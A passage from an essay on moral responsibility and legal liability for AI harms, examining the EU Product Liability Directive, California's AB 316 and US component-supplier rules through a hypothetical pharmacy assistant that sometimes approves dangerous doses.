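Even if the pharmacy case contained a gap, it would not meet the second condition, because the companies could have avoided the gap by exchanging two numbers and had no good reason not to.

### Liability and moral responsibility

Injured patients usually need compensation as well as an explanation, and a court can order a company to pay. Christian List has suggested strict liability as a second-best solution when an AI system cannot itself be responsible. Da Silva warns that legal liability can burden people who are not morally responsible and leave the gap in moral responsibility unfilled. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, is more hopeful about the law and thinks philosophers can learn about moral responsibility from legal responsibility, for example from rules that reverse the burden of proof.

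One way to test whether a legal rule tracks moral responsibility is to ask whether it would treat a company more leniently if the company had been less able to know about the danger or prevent it. If it would, the rule at least partly tracks responsibility. Otherwise, it only determines who pays.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU adopted its revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. National laws based on it must cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

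Software counts as a product, even when it runs on somebody else's computers. A pharmacy that has an assistant built and offers it under its own name is a manufacturer, and the provider's model is a component. The provider is also liable if a defect in its model made the assistant defective and the pharmacy had integrated the model or agreed to its integration. The patient can then claim her whole loss from either company, and the one that pays may be able to recover a share from the other.

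A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The provider could therefore argue that its model was sound and the pharmacy made it dangerous by letting it advise patients about doses. The 3% would weaken that argument, because the provider's own tests showed the fault before the pharmacy had built anything.

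Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as the product is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates has this control. So a provider that sells access to a model through a paid interface, and could replace the model at any time, can't use this defence.

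This reflects the moral difference between a provider that leaves a known fault in place and one that can no longer reach its copies. A separate exemption for free and open-source software reflects it less well because it depends on whether someone supplied the software outside a commercial activity, which is weak evidence of what they could have prevented.

A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when it put the product on the market or while it kept control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew. EU countries may remove this defence. If the directive had applied in 2024, a firm that had fine-tuned a model on insecure code might have tried this defence. The pharmacy's provider could not have, because it had already discovered the fault. The defence keeps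 a small part of the epistemic condition, but it does not protect a company that searched carefully but missed a defect others could have found.

Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that its product was defective if it fails to comply. They must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules partly resemble Kiener's answerability, because the company must account for its product or risk losing the case. A provider that told the pharmacy its test results were confidential might have to show them to a judge, who would take steps to protect trade secrets.

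It is less certain that a wrong answer makes the assistant a defective product, since the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The pharmacy could argue that its assistant also supplies information. The patient would reply that her complaint is about the software that produced the advice, which seems the better description of a fault that recurs in 3% of such conversations.

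On the whole, liability under the directive matches companies' control over a danger fairly well, but their knowledge of it rather poorly. A company whose manager ran a hundred tests that happened to miss the danger would owe as much as one whose manager ran none. When the manager was careful, the directive only assigns the cost, but to a company that could have done something about the danger.

### California's AB 316

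AB 316, which has been in force in California since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

The law rules out a plea that would be a poor moral excuse on most of the views discussed so far, and in this respect it matches moral responsibility. An example is the Dutch tax authority's claim that no human had decided to discriminate. The law doesn't make anyone liable who would otherwise have had a good defence.

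But the provider can still argue that it could not foresee how the pharmacy would use its model, and the pharmacy can still point to the provider's silence. The permitted and forbidden arguments are also similar. A lawyer who may not argue that the model acted by itself may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, using much the same evidence.

### American rules for component suppliers

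American courts have long had to decide when the supplier of a component should pay for harm caused by the finished product. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the rules in its 1998 *Restatement* on product liability, which many state courts follow. A supplier is liable if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the supplier of a sound component doesn't have to investigate what its customers build.

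DuPont benefited from rules of this kind. It sold Teflon to Vitek, which used it in jaw implants that broke down inside patients. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected the patients' claims against DuPont because Teflon had many safe uses and Vitek had designed the implants.

The pharmacy's provider knew of a fault and did not disclose it, whereas DuPont had told Vitek that it did not make Teflon for medical use. This difference weakens the provider's argument that it should be treated like DuPont because its model can write advertising copy well, despite sometimes giving in to insistent users.

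A 2016 California Supreme Court decision about asbestos deals with silence more directly. A supplier can rely on its customer to warn the people who use the product, but only if that reliance is reasonable. The supplier must also have warned the customer adequately, or have known that the customer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. A pharmacy knows that double doses are dangerous, but it has no special reason to know how often this model approves of them. The rule tracks moral responsibility well because it depends on what each company knew and what it told the other.

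The rule about substantial participation matches moral responsibility less well. It has some justification, since a supplier that helps to design a product has more control over the result. But a provider whose engineers spend a week helping the pharmacy test its assistant may increase its own legal risk, while one that sells its model and asks no questions stays safer. Morally, the help should usually count in the provider's favour, and deliberately not asking should count against it.

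It is still unclear how far these rules apply to foundation models, partly because American courts disagree about when software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with claims against Google as a component manufacturer after her 14-year-old son, who had been using Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide. She alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI's app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided whether that was true.
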